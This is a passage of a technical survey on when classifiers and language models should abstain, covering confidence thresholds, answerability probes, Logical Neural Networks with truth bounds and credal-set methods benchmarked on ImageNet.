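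A cautious designer could calculate a threshold for each known group and use the strictest. In the simulation with a 10% limit, this reduced the number of runs that violated the limit from 27 to 1, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. Even this threshold doesn't guarantee the error rate for a new group that is harder than all the known ones.

### High confidence far from the training data

Many image networks consist largely of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. These units divide the input space into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As t grows, an input multiplied by t eventually stays within one region. From then on, the difference between two logits usually grows in proportion to t, and softmax depends only on these differences.

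Suppose the two logits are 2t and t, where t grows as the input moves away from the data. The larger softmax probability is 0.73 at t = 1, 0.993 at t = 5 and 0.99995 at t = 10. The network becomes more confident, although there is no more evidence for its prediction. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that ReLU networks almost always behave this way.

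The proof applies less directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum and can't be scaled up forever, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also points out. The proof shows that ordinary training doesn't force confidence down on unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't predict a network's confidence on a particular photo of a foggy street. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence far from the training data, with little loss of accuracy on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class whose probability overtakes the others far from the training data. A system could treat that class as a refusal.

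Confidence can also stay high in much larger models when their inputs are damaged. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) corrupted some of the inputs to models that combine several kinds of media. For Google's Gemini 2.5, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, while average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%.

### Correctness and answerability

A language model may get the answer to "In what year did Norway separate from Sweden?" right (1905) or wrong, but "In what year did Norway separate from Brazil?" has no answer. A low confidence score might lead to a refusal on the second question, but only by luck, because the score measures how likely the model's wording is and doesn't test whether Norway was ever joined to Brazil.

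*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) examined this difference in five open language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Most models were given 150 questions with an answer and 150 without. Wagner sorted the questions into those the model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those with no answer, then compared answer confidence, based on word probabilities, with the output of a probe that reads the model's internal activity before the model answers.

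On the smallest model, average answer confidence in standardised units was 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. Confidence therefore separated correct answers from the other two groups but hardly distinguished wrong answers from unanswerable questions. The probe's averages, in the same order, were 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90, so it separated answerable from unanswerable questions but not correct answers from wrong ones. The other four models showed much the same pattern.

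The probe's AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on these questions overstates its ability. A classifier given only the words each question contained reached 0.87, because the unanswerable questions differed from the answerable ones in subject and vocabulary. Wagner therefore also used real Reddit questions, some with false premises. On these, the word-based classifier fell to 0.59 and the probe to between 0.69 and 0.73, while answer confidence was close to chance, at 0.50 to 0.58.

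When told to look for false premises, Llama-3.1-8B objected to 74% of them, but also to 57% of sound premises. When Wagner gave the instruction only for questions with a low probe score, these rates fell to 42% and 14%, and the share of objections that were justified rose from 56% to 75%.

### Requiring both scores to pass

Wagner's two-score policy answers only if the scores for answerability and answer confidence each reach their own threshold. He chose the thresholds on one part of the data, tested them against two limits on a second part, and measured performance on a third. The limits allowed the policy to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and to let through at most 50% of the model's wrong answers. Wagner calculated a separate binomial bound for each rate, so that both bounds would hold together with 90% confidence.

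The table shows the share of the model's correct answers that each policy kept. This differs from ordinary coverage, which counts all inputs. "Passed" means both bounds were within their limits.

| Model | Confidence only | Answerability only | Learned combination | Both thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12%, passed | 50%, failed | 88%, passed | 62%, failed |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38%, failed | 12%, failed | 75%, failed | 75%, failed |
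| Qwen2.5-7B | 27%, passed | 55%, passed | 73%, failed | 100%, failed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31%, passed | 44%, passed | 81%, passed | 75%, passed |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41%, failed | 35%, passed | 47%, failed | 47%, passed |

The two-score policy passed on two of the five models. On Llama it kept more than twice as many correct answers as a confidence threshold did, though a learned combination of the two scores kept slightly more. Wagner's detailed results show that answerability alone also passed on Qwen2.5-14B, although he writes that only the two-score policy did.

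The policy failed narrowly on Qwen2.5-3B. It answered one of 28 unanswerable questions, which gave an upper bound of 16% against a limit of 15%. On Gemma it let through 7 of 22 wrong answers, for an upper bound of 52%. The shares in the table rest on only 8 to 17 correct answers per model. Llama's 75%, for example, is 12 out of 16. Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data for four of the models. The two-score policy passed 68 times on Llama and 18 times on Gemma. When it passed, it rarely exceeded a limit on the test questions.

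The limits are loose. For 100 answerable questions, of which Llama would get 42 right, and 100 unanswerable ones, they would allow 29 wrong answers and 15 answers to unanswerable questions, along with about 32 correct ones. That is a selective risk of 58%. The policy did much better on the certification data, where it let through 3 of 18 wrong answers and answered none of the 41 unanswerable questions. However, 18 to 23 wrong answers per model were too few to certify a much stricter limit.

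### A threshold stated in words

A user who cannot see a model's confidence scores might put the threshold in the prompt. For example, the user can tell the model that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining t points. Answering then earns more points on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds t, as in the exam scoring described earlier.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this rule on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With t at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. One version made inconsistent decisions on 40% of questions,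 such as refusing at one threshold and then answering at a stricter one.

The models might have lacked a usable estimate of their own chances, so Moon also supplied one in the prompt. If the supplied chance of an answer being right is 70%, the model should answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46, but its abstention on ordinary questions rose by only about 3 points between the two thresholds. Larger models may respond more to the threshold. Moon cites an earlier case study in which four frontier models abstained more as t rose, but still scored lower at t = 0.75 and 0.9 than a system that always abstains.

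Training helped only partly. Moon trained one model on four thresholds, and it answered fewer questions as the threshold t rose, including at thresholds it had not been trained on. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made the model answer 93% of questions at t = 0.75.

A threshold applied outside the model does change the number of answers. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, recalibrated the resulting score on labelled questions and compared it with the threshold t. Coverage fell from 46% at t = 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. However, the labelled questions had to be similar to the ones being tested. At t = 0.75, recalibrating on the trivia collection TriviaQA and testing on another, PopQA, did worse than refusing every question. Recalibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA led to too many refusals.

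### Monitoring shift and resetting thresholds

Defenders of confidence thresholds can reply that operators can detect a shift in the data and restore the guarantee by using new labels to reset the threshold. *TRUST* (2026) gives some support for this. It trained breast-screening models on one collection of scans and used part of another to choose new thresholds, without retraining the models. The proposed model met the required 98% recall (the share of cancers detected) while still dismissing some scans as clear. A conventionally trained model failed to reach 98% even with a new threshold.

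The operator first has to notice the shift. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) presents a method that raises an alarm when coverage leaves its expected range. The method needs no labels, but it could easily miss a change like the one in Zhou and Wang's simulation, where coverage moved by two points.

Monitoring the inputs themselves can also fail. *Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) tested a monitor on laboratory measurements of cells. The monitor refused 31% of subjects overall, and the classifier's error rate was 33% among those and 13% among the rest. But the monitor refused almost none of the subjects in a group affected by shift over time, where the classifier's error rate was 16%.

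For a 5% error limit, the 59 freshly labeled answers mentioned earlier are enough only if none are wrong; if five are wrong, 208 are needed. If the guarantee has to hold across ten resets, each reset takes 104 answers even with no errors. These must be a random sample of the answers the system would give, so experts have to recheck work that the system was supposed to take over. People already examine the inputs it refuses, but those labels don't show how often the accepted answers are wrong. For questions that may have no answer, the experts also have to decide whether one exists.

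Some methods rely on assumptions instead of new labels. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) uses old labelled examples and new unlabelled inputs. If night photographs were 5% of the old sample and are 50% of the new inputs, each old night photograph counts ten times as much. This works only if the old sample contains night photographs, the link between image and label hasn't changed, and the operator knows how much the frequency of each kind of input has changed. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026), which concerns safety checks on power grids, treats that change in frequency as unknown and calibrates on a fresh sample instead.

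*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a system that passes through a series of conditions and may receive a labelled batch after each one. Until the batch arrives, the operator has to either refuse everything or accept an unknown error rate.

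## Logical Neural Networks: lower and upper bounds on truth

Interval abstention needs a lower and an upper bound on the truth of each statement. *Logical Neural Networks* (Riegel, Gray and colleagues, 2020) shows how a network built from logical rules can calculate these bounds.

### Two bounds for every statement

In a Logical Neural Network, each neuron stands for a statement or for a connective such as "and", whereas most neurons in an ordinary neural network have no clear meaning. The rule "if a patient has a fever and a cough, the patient has flu" needs five neurons: one each for fever, cough and flu, one for "and", and one for "if … then".

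Every neuron represents a statement and stores a lower bound L and an upper bound U on how true it is, where 0 means completely false and 1 means completely true. A statement with no evidence for or against it starts at [0, 1], in keeping with the open-world assumption.

A threshold α, greater than one half and at most 1, sorts the bounds into four main states. With α = 0.9 they are:

| Lower bound | Upper bound | State |
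| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | True |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | False |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.9 to 1 | Unknown |
| Higher than the upper bound | Lower than the lower bound | Contradiction |

Some intervals fit none of these. For example, a statement with bounds [0.6, 0.8] is more true than false, but not true enough to count as true. The network only returns the bounds. A designer who wants interval abstention can have the system answer when a statement counts as true or false and refuse otherwise.

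### How the bounds tighten

The network can use several kinds of logic. One of the simplest is Łukasiewicz logic, which calculates with degrees of truth as follows:

- not x = 1 − x
- x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x or y = min(1, x + y)
- if x then y = min(1, 1 − x + y)

When x and y are 0 or 1, these formulas give the same results as ordinary logic. For values in between, "and" adds up how far each input falls short of 1, so if x is 0.9 and y is 0.8, "x and y" is 0.7. The full network also has adjustable weights that make some conditions count more than others, but the examples below leave them out.

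Inference alternates between an upward and a downward pass. The upward pass starts from the individual statements and calculates bounds for the formulas that contain them. For "and" and "or", it calculates the formula's lower bound from the lower bounds of its parts, and the upper bound from their upper bounds. For "not", it subtracts each bound from 1 and swaps them, so if x lies in [0.2, 0.3], "not x" lies in [0.7, 0.8].

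The downward pass works from a formula back to its parts. Suppose the rule "if x then y" is true to at least degree r. Then

L_y ≥ L_x + r − 1 and U_x ≤ 1 − r + U_y.

The first inequality generalises the step from "x" and "if x then y" to "y". The second generalises the step from "not y" and "if x then y" to "not x". The network can therefore use any statement as evidence or infer its truth from other statements, whereas an ordinary classifier only infers its label from its inputs.

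When several rules give bounds for the same statement, the network keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound, so an interval can tighten but never widen during inference. Riegel and colleagues use this to prove that inference converges. Lower bounds can only rise, to at most 1, and upper bounds can only fall, to at least 0, so neither can keep moving by any fixed amount forever. After a finite number of passes, all the bounds are as close to their final values as the user wants.

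The theorem covers propositional logic, where the list of statements is fixed. It doesn't extend to first-order logic, where a general rule about objects, such as "every number has a successor", can keep producing new ones. Even when the bounds converge, L and U may not meet, and the final interval may still be [0, 1].

### A patient who may have flu

Suppose the rule "if fever and cough, then flu" is completely true, the patient definitely has a fever, and α is 0.9. Nobody has asked about a cough, so its bounds are [0, 1]. The lower bound for "fever and cough" is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and the upper bound is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The downward pass gives flu a lower bound of 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Nothing lowers its upper bound, because a patient without a cough could still have flu. Flu stays at [0, 1], so the system abstains.

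Now suppose a recording of the patient sets the bounds for cough to [0.95, 1]. The bounds for "fever and cough" become [0.95, 1], and so do the bounds for flu. The lower bound for flu is above 0.9, so the system answers that the patient has flu.

A second rule, also completely true, is "if vaccinated, then not flu". The patient's records put "vaccinated" at [0.9, 1], so "not flu" has a lower bound of 0.9 and "flu" has an upper bound of 0.1. Without the information about the cough, "flu" would be at [0, 0.1] and the system would answer "no flu". The cough information raises the lower bound to 0.95, which is a contradiction because it is higher than the upper bound of 0.1.

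If inference continues, the contradiction spreads. Because flu now has an upper bound of 0.1, the first rule lowers the upper bound of "fever and cough" to 0.1. Cough then gets an upper bound of 0.1, and fever, although it was definite, gets an upper bound of 0.15. Riegel and colleagues suggest that the system can stop as soon as a contradiction appears and adjust the network's parameters from there.

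Part of training these networks is removing contradictions. The training loss adds up the amounts by which lower bounds exceed upper bounds, and training can reduce it by making the network rely less on some rules or facts. In the example, lowering the truth of both rules to 0.575 would be just enough to remove the contradiction. Flu would get a lower bound of 0.95 + 0.575 − 1 = 0.525 and an upper bound of 1 − (0.9 + 0.575 − 1) = 0.525. The system still couldn't answer, because 0.525 is far from both 0.9 and 0.1.

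### Half true and unknown

The intervals [0, 1] and [0.5, 0.5] both lead to a refusal, but they differ in the same way as the unrecorded birthday and the ambiguous stroke described earlier. One more fact may settle the question when the interval is [0, 1], as the information about the cough did. At [0.5, 0.5], the network has already fixed the degree of truth, and because bounds never widen, further inference can only leave the interval unchanged or produce a contradiction. For example, "This man is tall" might be half true of a man of medium height even after someone has measured him to the millimetre.

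A system could therefore, for example, ask for a missing fact in the first case and pass the question to a person in the second.

This distinction disappears if a designer averages the bounds, as Toleubay, Agravante and colleagues (2023) did in *Utterance Classification with Logical Neural Network*. They used a Logical Neural Network to classify what patients said in therapy sessions. A parser turned each reply into simple statements, for example that the speaker has medication. Four "and" neurons, one each for anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal thoughts, then combined these statements. Toleubay and colleagues averaged each neuron's two bounds into one score and compared it with a threshold.

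| Bounds | Meaning | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| [0, 1] | Unknown | 0.5 |
| [0.5, 0.5] | Half true | 0.5 |
| [0.9, 0.1] | Contradiction | 0.5 |

No threshold on the average can separate these three cases. In the flu example, the contradictory bounds of 0.95 and 0.1 average 0.525, the same value that remained after both rules were weakened.

Averaging the bounds may have done little harm in this system, because the distinction between unknown and false had already been lost. Toleubay and colleagues made the closed-world assumption and marked every statement that didn't appear in a reply as false. When all the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the upward pass gives equal lower and upper bounds, so averaging them loses no information.

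The classifier's results were mostly poor. The version that Toleubay and colleagues considered good overall used only statements specific to one disorder. Its AUROC for depression was 0.79, close to the 0.83 of BERT, a standard language network. For suicidal thoughts and anxiety it scored 0.51 and 0.50, no better than chance, while BERT scored 0.73 and 0.81. For schizophrenia, the results table gives 0.43 and the text gives 0.57, the score that reversing the ranking would produce. The logical network's main advantage was that its weights showed which statements had influenced the result. Toleubay and colleagues didn't test whether it could tell when to abstain.

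### From degrees of truth to probabilities

Chow's rule doesn't apply directly to degrees of truth, because a degree of truth of 0.9 is not a 90% probability. Riegel and colleagues therefore describe a variant that puts bounds on probabilities instead.

*Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (Azzolini, Riguzzi and Swift, 2025) illustrates such bounds with an urn in which 30% of the balls are red, 10% are blue, and the remaining 60% are either blue or yellow. The probability of drawing a blue ball is at least 10% and at most 70%. Many probability distributions fit these facts, and together they form a credal set. If a count showed that 20% of the balls were yellow, the probability of drawing blue would be exactly 50%.

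The variant changes some of the formulas so that they hold however the statements depend on each other. For "x or y", the lower bound is the larger of the two lower bounds, because "x or y" is at least as probable as the likelier of the two statements. The upper bound is the sum of the two upper bounds, capped at 1. For "x and y", the upper bound is the smaller of the two upper bounds, and the lower bound is the same as in Łukasiewicz logic.

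The theorem applies when at least one probability distribution fits everything the user has entered. The network's final bounds for any formula then contain that formula's probability under every such distribution.

In the flu example, the variant gives the same bounds as before. With cough at [0.95, 1] and only the first rule, the probability of flu is at least 0.95 under every distribution consistent with the inputs. If the loss is 10 for an error and 1 for a refusal, as in the earlier discussion of Chow's rule, answering "flu" has an expected loss of at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so it is better than refusing. When the second rule produces a contradiction, the theorem implies that no probability distribution fits all the inputs.

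However, the bounds can be wider than necessary. Suppose A has a probability of exactly 0.5. "A or not A" is certain, but the variant calculates a lower bound of 0.5 and an upper bound of 1, so with α = 0.9 the system would refuse to confirm it. For the same reason, the network can fail to detect an inconsistency. If a user wrongly entered an upper bound of 0.6 for "A or not A", the result would be [0.5, 0.6], which appears consistent even though no probability distribution satisfies it.

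*Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics* (2020) provides an inference method for degrees of truth that is sound (it derives only what follows from the inputs) and complete (it derives everything that follows).

### The experiments of 2020

Riegel and colleagues tested the networks on three tasks. The first, called "smokers and friends", has eight imaginary people, some facts about who smokes, who has cancer and who is friends with whom, and general rules such as "friends of smokers smoke". Five of the rules came from earlier work, and a program derived three more from the data. The eight rules produced 121 contradictions, 117 of them from two of the derived rules. Training removed all the contradictions by weakening rules and facts.

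The rule about friends of smokers ended up with bounds of [0.65, 1]. An earlier system, Logic Tensor Networks, had rated the same rule as 96% satisfied despite evidence against it. For someone whose friend definitely smokes, the rule gives "this person smokes" a lower bound of only 0.65 (ignoring the weights), so with α = 0.9 the system would abstain. Weakening the rules therefore replaces contradictions with refusals, but the experiment doesn't show how often the refusals would be justified.

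The second task was the Lehigh University Benchmark (LUBM), a set of 14 questions about an artificial university described by 102,707 facts. After three rounds of inference, the network found every correct answer and gave no wrong ones. Stardog, a commercial reasoning program, did equally well. Two other programs, Virtuoso and Blazegraph, also gave no wrong answers but found only 72% and 78% of the correct ones on average. This is good evidence that the network doesn't leave questions open when facts and rules known with certainty settle them, but weaker evidence of how it handles uncertain facts. In a further test, Riegel and colleagues inserted wrong rules. The resulting contradictions revealed which rules were wrong, so the network could reduce their influence.

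The third task came from TPTP, a library of more than 22,000 problems for theorem-proving programs. Riegel and colleagues started with 937 problems on common-sense reasoning and removed those that used functions or equality, which the network couldn't handle. Only 25 remained, and the network proved all of them within seconds.

None of the three experiments measured selective risk at different levels of coverage. They show that the network can reason correctly and detect conflicts, but not whether refusing based on its truth bounds leads to fewer errors than using a confidence threshold that refuses equally often.

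### A test of abstention on American and British English

A test of a later network built on the same ideas comes closer to such a comparison. Sulc (2025), in *Modal Logical Neural Networks*, added "necessarily" and "possibly" and tested the network on sentences in American or British English. The training set contained 1,771 sentences that clearly belonged to one or the other. The test set also had 9,207 neutral sentences, which had signs of neither dialect or of both, such as "lorry" together with the spelling "color". The right response to these was to choose neither label.

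A trained network gave each sentence one score for American features and another for British ones. Fixed rules then turned these scores into a label. Features counted as possible if their score was above 0.1 and as necessary if it was above 0.9. The system labelled a sentence American if American features were necessary and British ones weren't possible. If both or neither were possible, it labelled the sentence neutral, which amounts to abstaining.

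Sulc compared this with a plain classifier and with conformal prediction, a statistical method that here used softmax confidence and an error rate of 5%.

| System | Neutral sentences recognised | American sentences labelled correctly | British sentences labelled correctly | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain classifier | 0% | 97% | 34% | 2.6% |
| Conformal prediction | 34% | 78% | 0% | 35.1% |
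| Logical rules | 100% | 72% | 58% | 99.1% |

When the rule-based system chose a dialect, it was almost always right. Its overall accuracy is less impressive, because the published figures imply that about 97% of the test sentences were neutral, so a program that refused every sentence would have been about 97% accurate. The system failed to label 28% of the clearly American sentences and 42% of the clearly British ones.

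The test also favours the rules, since they define "neutral" in nearly the same way as the test set does. Sulc describes it as a controlled probe, not a realistic test of dialect recognition. The system's success may also have little to do with intervals. The softmax probabilities of a two-label classifier must add up to 1, so a lack of American features makes "British" look more probable, whereas two separate scores can both be low. A confidence threshold on each separate score might have worked just as well, but the comparison didn't include one.

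Sulc's plot of risk against coverage shows the rule-based system as a single point and conformal prediction as a curve. Varying the cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9 would have shown how many more clear sentences the system could answer before it made errors. The experiment shows that explicit rules can recognise a kind of input absent from training, provided someone has described it in advance.

### When the rules are wrong

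The theorem about probabilities assumes the rules are true. The rule that vaccinated people don't get flu is false, since vaccines sometimes fail. Without information about a cough, the system would have confidently answered "no flu" because of that rule. A contradiction reveals a bad rule only if other evidence conflicts with the rule's conclusion.

In another of Sulc's experiments, enforcing inaccurate rules made the network less accurate. The task was to label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or other part of speech. Sulc deliberately used ten oversimplified grammar rules and trained the network to obey them. At the strongest setting, violations fell by 36.8%, but accuracy dropped from 99.4% to 91.5%.

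The calculation can also produce incorrect bounds. Riegel and colleagues found that this could happen in the downward pass of a version of the 2020 network that reshapes each neuron's formula to make learning easier. If "x and y" is false and x is true, y must be false, but the calculation lowered the upper bounds of both x and y to 0, which contradicted x being true. They fix this by calculating the bound in two ways and keeping the looser one.

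In the same version, α must be greater than n/(n + 1), where n is the largest number of parts that any connective joins. A rule with four conditions requires an α above 0.8, and one with twenty requires an α above 0.95, regardless of how harmful errors and refusals are.

### When the bounds are too wide

Small uncertainties add up quickly. If a rule has two conditions, each with a lower bound of 0.95, their conjunction has a lower bound of 0.9. With three conditions the bound is 0.85, so at α = 0.9 the system can no longer draw the conclusion. With twenty it is 0. Uncertainty also adds up over long chains of reasoning. If each rule in a chain has a lower bound of 0.97, a conclusion drawn from a definite fact has a lower bound of 0.91 after three steps but only 0.88 after four.

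In the probability variant, this caution is justified in the worst case. Twenty conditions that each fail 5% of the time could fail on different occasions, so that they never all hold at once. If the failures were independent, all twenty would hold about 36% of the time. Knowing this would allow much tighter bounds, but the formulas don't use information about independence.

Interval width may also be a poor guide to when a system should refuse. In regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a label, *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) found that a learned refusal rule worked better than refusing to answer when intervals were widest.

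### Where the input intervals come from

A neural network can supply the starting bounds, for example by detecting a cough in a recording. If it outputs [0.95, 1] but such outputs are right only 70% of the time, the rule carries the error into the bounds for flu, and the system answers when it should abstain. Entering a softmax score of 0.95 as [0.95, 0.95] would be no better, because it treats the score as exact without justification.

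Azzolini and colleagues warn that even carefully calibrated softmax scores may not be probabilities in any useful sense. They propose using a confusion matrix, a table showing how often each predicted label matched each true label on test data. Suppose a drone's image classifier labelled 20 test images "truck" and was right about 18. The observed frequency is 0.9, but the usual 95% interval for a sample this small runs from about 0.68 to 0.99. With 180 correct out of 200, it narrows to between 0.85 and 0.94. Unlike a single score of 0.9, the interval reflects how much evidence there is. Other methods train a network to output probability intervals directly.

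An interval based on test data describes the average image with that label, not each individual image, and it may be far too narrow under distribution shift. The logical network would still calculate its conclusions correctly from the wrong bounds, and the error would show only if another fact or rule contradicted them.

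## Probability intervals against plain confidence on the same images

A Logical Neural Network tightens lower and upper bounds on truth, but it needs initial bounds from another source. An image classifier can produce its own bounds as a credal set over the labels. This lets researchers compare intervals with ordinary confidence on the same photographs, and sometimes on the outputs of the same trained networks.

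### Three ways to produce intervals

The most common method is to train several networks, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. The networks start from different random weights or train on the images in a different order. If one gives "cat" a probability of 0.55 and another gives it 0.40, the interval for "cat" is [0.40, 0.55].

A single network can also produce intervals if its weights are intervals, as in one design in Manchingal's *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025). A weight of [0.2, 0.4] multiplied by an input of 3 contributes [0.6, 1.2] to the next layer. The output layer turns the final intervals into a lower and an upper probability for each label.

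The third method, from *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025), considers all models that fit the training data nearly as well as the best one. A model's relative likelihood is the probability it gives to the training labels, divided by the probability the best model gives them. Suppose ten training images look just like the new one and nine of them show cats. The best estimate for "cat" is 0.9, but every value from 0.60 to almost 1 has a relative likelihood of at least 0.1. With 90 cats in 100 such images, the range narrows to 0.82–0.95.

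Nobody can search through every possible neural network, so this method needs an approximation. One version starts several networks with a strong bias towards different labels and stops training each one when it fits the data well enough. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, use a single trained network and count the training images with similar features, giving closer ones more weight. An image unlike any training example has little evidence behind it, so it gets wide intervals.

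### Interval dominance

One label dominates another if its lower probability is higher than the other's upper probability. Under the rule of interval dominance, the system drops every dominated label. It answers if one label remains, and otherwise it abstains or returns all the labels that remain. Here is an example with two networks:

| Label | Network 1 | Network 2 | Lower | Upper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
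| cat | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| dog | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| fox | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The upper probability of "fox" is below the lower probability of "cat", so the system drops "fox". The intervals for "cat" and "dog" overlap, so it abstains or returns "cat or dog". If both networks had instead given the average of these outputs, (0.475, 0.425, 0.10), each interval would shrink to a point and the system would answer "cat". A classifier that uses only the averaged probabilities can't tell these two situations apart.

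However, that answer has a 52.5% chance of being wrong even if the probabilities are accurate. If an error has a loss of 10 and a refusal a loss of 1, as in the earlier example of Chow's rule, answering has an expected loss of 5.25. Interval dominance detects ignorance, in the form of disagreement, but not ambiguity, except in an exact tie. To account for both, a designer can require a lower probability of at least 0.9. The chosen label then dominates the others, because none of them can have an upper probability above 0.1.

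Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, point out that the rule has no threshold to tune and show that adding a network can only widen the intervals. In the example, a third network with the output (0.30, 0.25, 0.45) would make "fox" a possible answer again. Because a single network with a different output can block an answer that all the others support, the size of the ensemble works rather like a hidden threshold, which nobody has derived from the harm done by errors and refusals.

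Interval dominance can refuse even when all the networks rank the same label first. Suppose two networks give "cat", "dog" and a third label probabilities of (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and (0.52, 0.45, 0.03). Both rank "cat" first, but the rule refuses because the upper probability of "dog", 0.45, exceeds the lower probability of "cat", 0.40. Maximality, a less cautious rule, would answer "cat" here, because it drops a label if some other label is more probable under every distribution in the credal set. E-admissibility keeps only labels that are the most probable under at least one distribution in the set. Both alternatives need the full credal set, whereas interval dominance needs only the two bounds for each label.

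### The probly benchmark

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, November 2026) contains the broadest comparison of these methods. It presents a software package of the same name and uses it to test 23 methods and an ordinary network on ImageNet. All of them used the ResNet50 design, and each result is an average over three runs. The main ensembles had ten networks.

To test refusal, Hofman and colleagues rejected test images in order of total uncertainty, which includes both ambiguity and ignorance, starting with the most uncertain. For the few methods without such a measure, they used another one from the original paper. They then plotted the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share of images rejected. The area under this accuracy–rejection curve is the average accuracy over all rejection rates.

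A second test measured how well uncertainty due to ignorance separated ImageNet photographs from unfamiliar ones. The "near" collections show objects that resemble ImageNet's categories but belong to none of them, while the "far" collections show textures, plants and animals. The table gives the AUROC.

| Method | Area under accuracy–rejection curve | Near images, AUROC | Far images, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
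| Ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Deep ensemble (average of ten networks) | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Bayesian network (random weights, 100 samples) | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| DDU (density of features) | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Credal: ten Bayesian networks | 0.934 | 0.800 | 0.823 |
| Credal: all mixtures of ten networks | 0.931 | 0.800 | 0.825 |
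| Credal: intervals from the deep ensemble | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Credal: relative likelihood | 0.927 | 0.806 | 0.827 |
| Credal: network with interval outputs | 0.921 | 0.754 | 0.755 |
| Credal: efficient approximation with one network | 0.860 | 0.644 | 0.678 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior network (evidential) | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

The ten methods missing from the table scored between 0.887 and 0.927 on the first test. Only six of the 23 methods beat the ordinary network, and three of those were credal. A credal method also had the lowest score overall. Hofman and colleagues conclude that, for refusal, the method of building the ensemble matters more than the choice to represent its output as a set or an average.

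The gains were small: the deep ensemble cut the average error rate from 7.3% to 6.5%, removing about one error in nine. Training an ensemble took roughly 25 hours, compared with 3 for a single network. On CIFAR-10, where errors are much rarer, the ensemble raised the score from 0.993 to 0.997, which more than halves the average error rate.

The ordinary network did clearly worse than the best methods on unfamiliar images. Its AUROC for the far collections was 0.779, against 0.828 for the intervals from the deep ensemble and 0.820 for the plain ensemble. The last two use the same ten trained networks, which makes their comparison especially informative. On ImageNet, the intervals were slightly worse at choosing which photographs to refuse (0.930 against 0.935) and slightly better at recognising unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-10, the two tied at 0.997 for refusal, and the intervals were better at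 recognising both near (0.918 against 0.901) and far (0.952 against 0.928) unfamiliar images.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much the same in an earlier study, *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*. They also built intervals and averages from identical predictions, using six kinds of model and ten runs of each, and neither was consistently better. The differences were clearer on unfamiliar images than in selective prediction, and they depended on the formula used to turn each representation into a number.

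### One number per image

The probly benchmark reduces each credal set to a single score and rejects the images with the highest scores, rather than applying interval dominance. For most of the credal methods, this score is the upper entropy, the highest entropy of any distribution in the set.

In the example with the cat and the dog, the upper entropy is 1.369 bits when the two networks disagree and 1.367 bits when both give the average. The deep ensemble's score, which is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, is 1.367 bits in both cases. The benchmark would therefore rank the two images almost equally, although a classifier using interval dominance refuses one and answers the other. The benchmark's results show how well the scores rank images, but not how well the interval rule works.

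The score used for ignorance separates the two cases. For an ensemble, it is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. It is 0.018 bits in the case where the networks disagree and 0 when they agree. The score is better at detecting unfamiliar images than errors in general, because many errors come from ambiguous images on which the networks agree.

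The choice of score can matter more than the choice of method. Hofman and colleagues repeated the refusal test for eight of the methods on ImageNet, replacing entropy with 1 minus the largest averaged probability, which amounts to ordinary confidence. Switching scores reduced the average selective risk from 9.8% to 7.5% for an ensemble with ten output layers on one shared network, but raised it from 7.0% to 8.0% for the Bayesian network. Both changes are larger than the gap between the ordinary network and the best method. Hofman and colleagues call the scores nearly interchangeable for refusal, which is true of most of the methods but not of these two.

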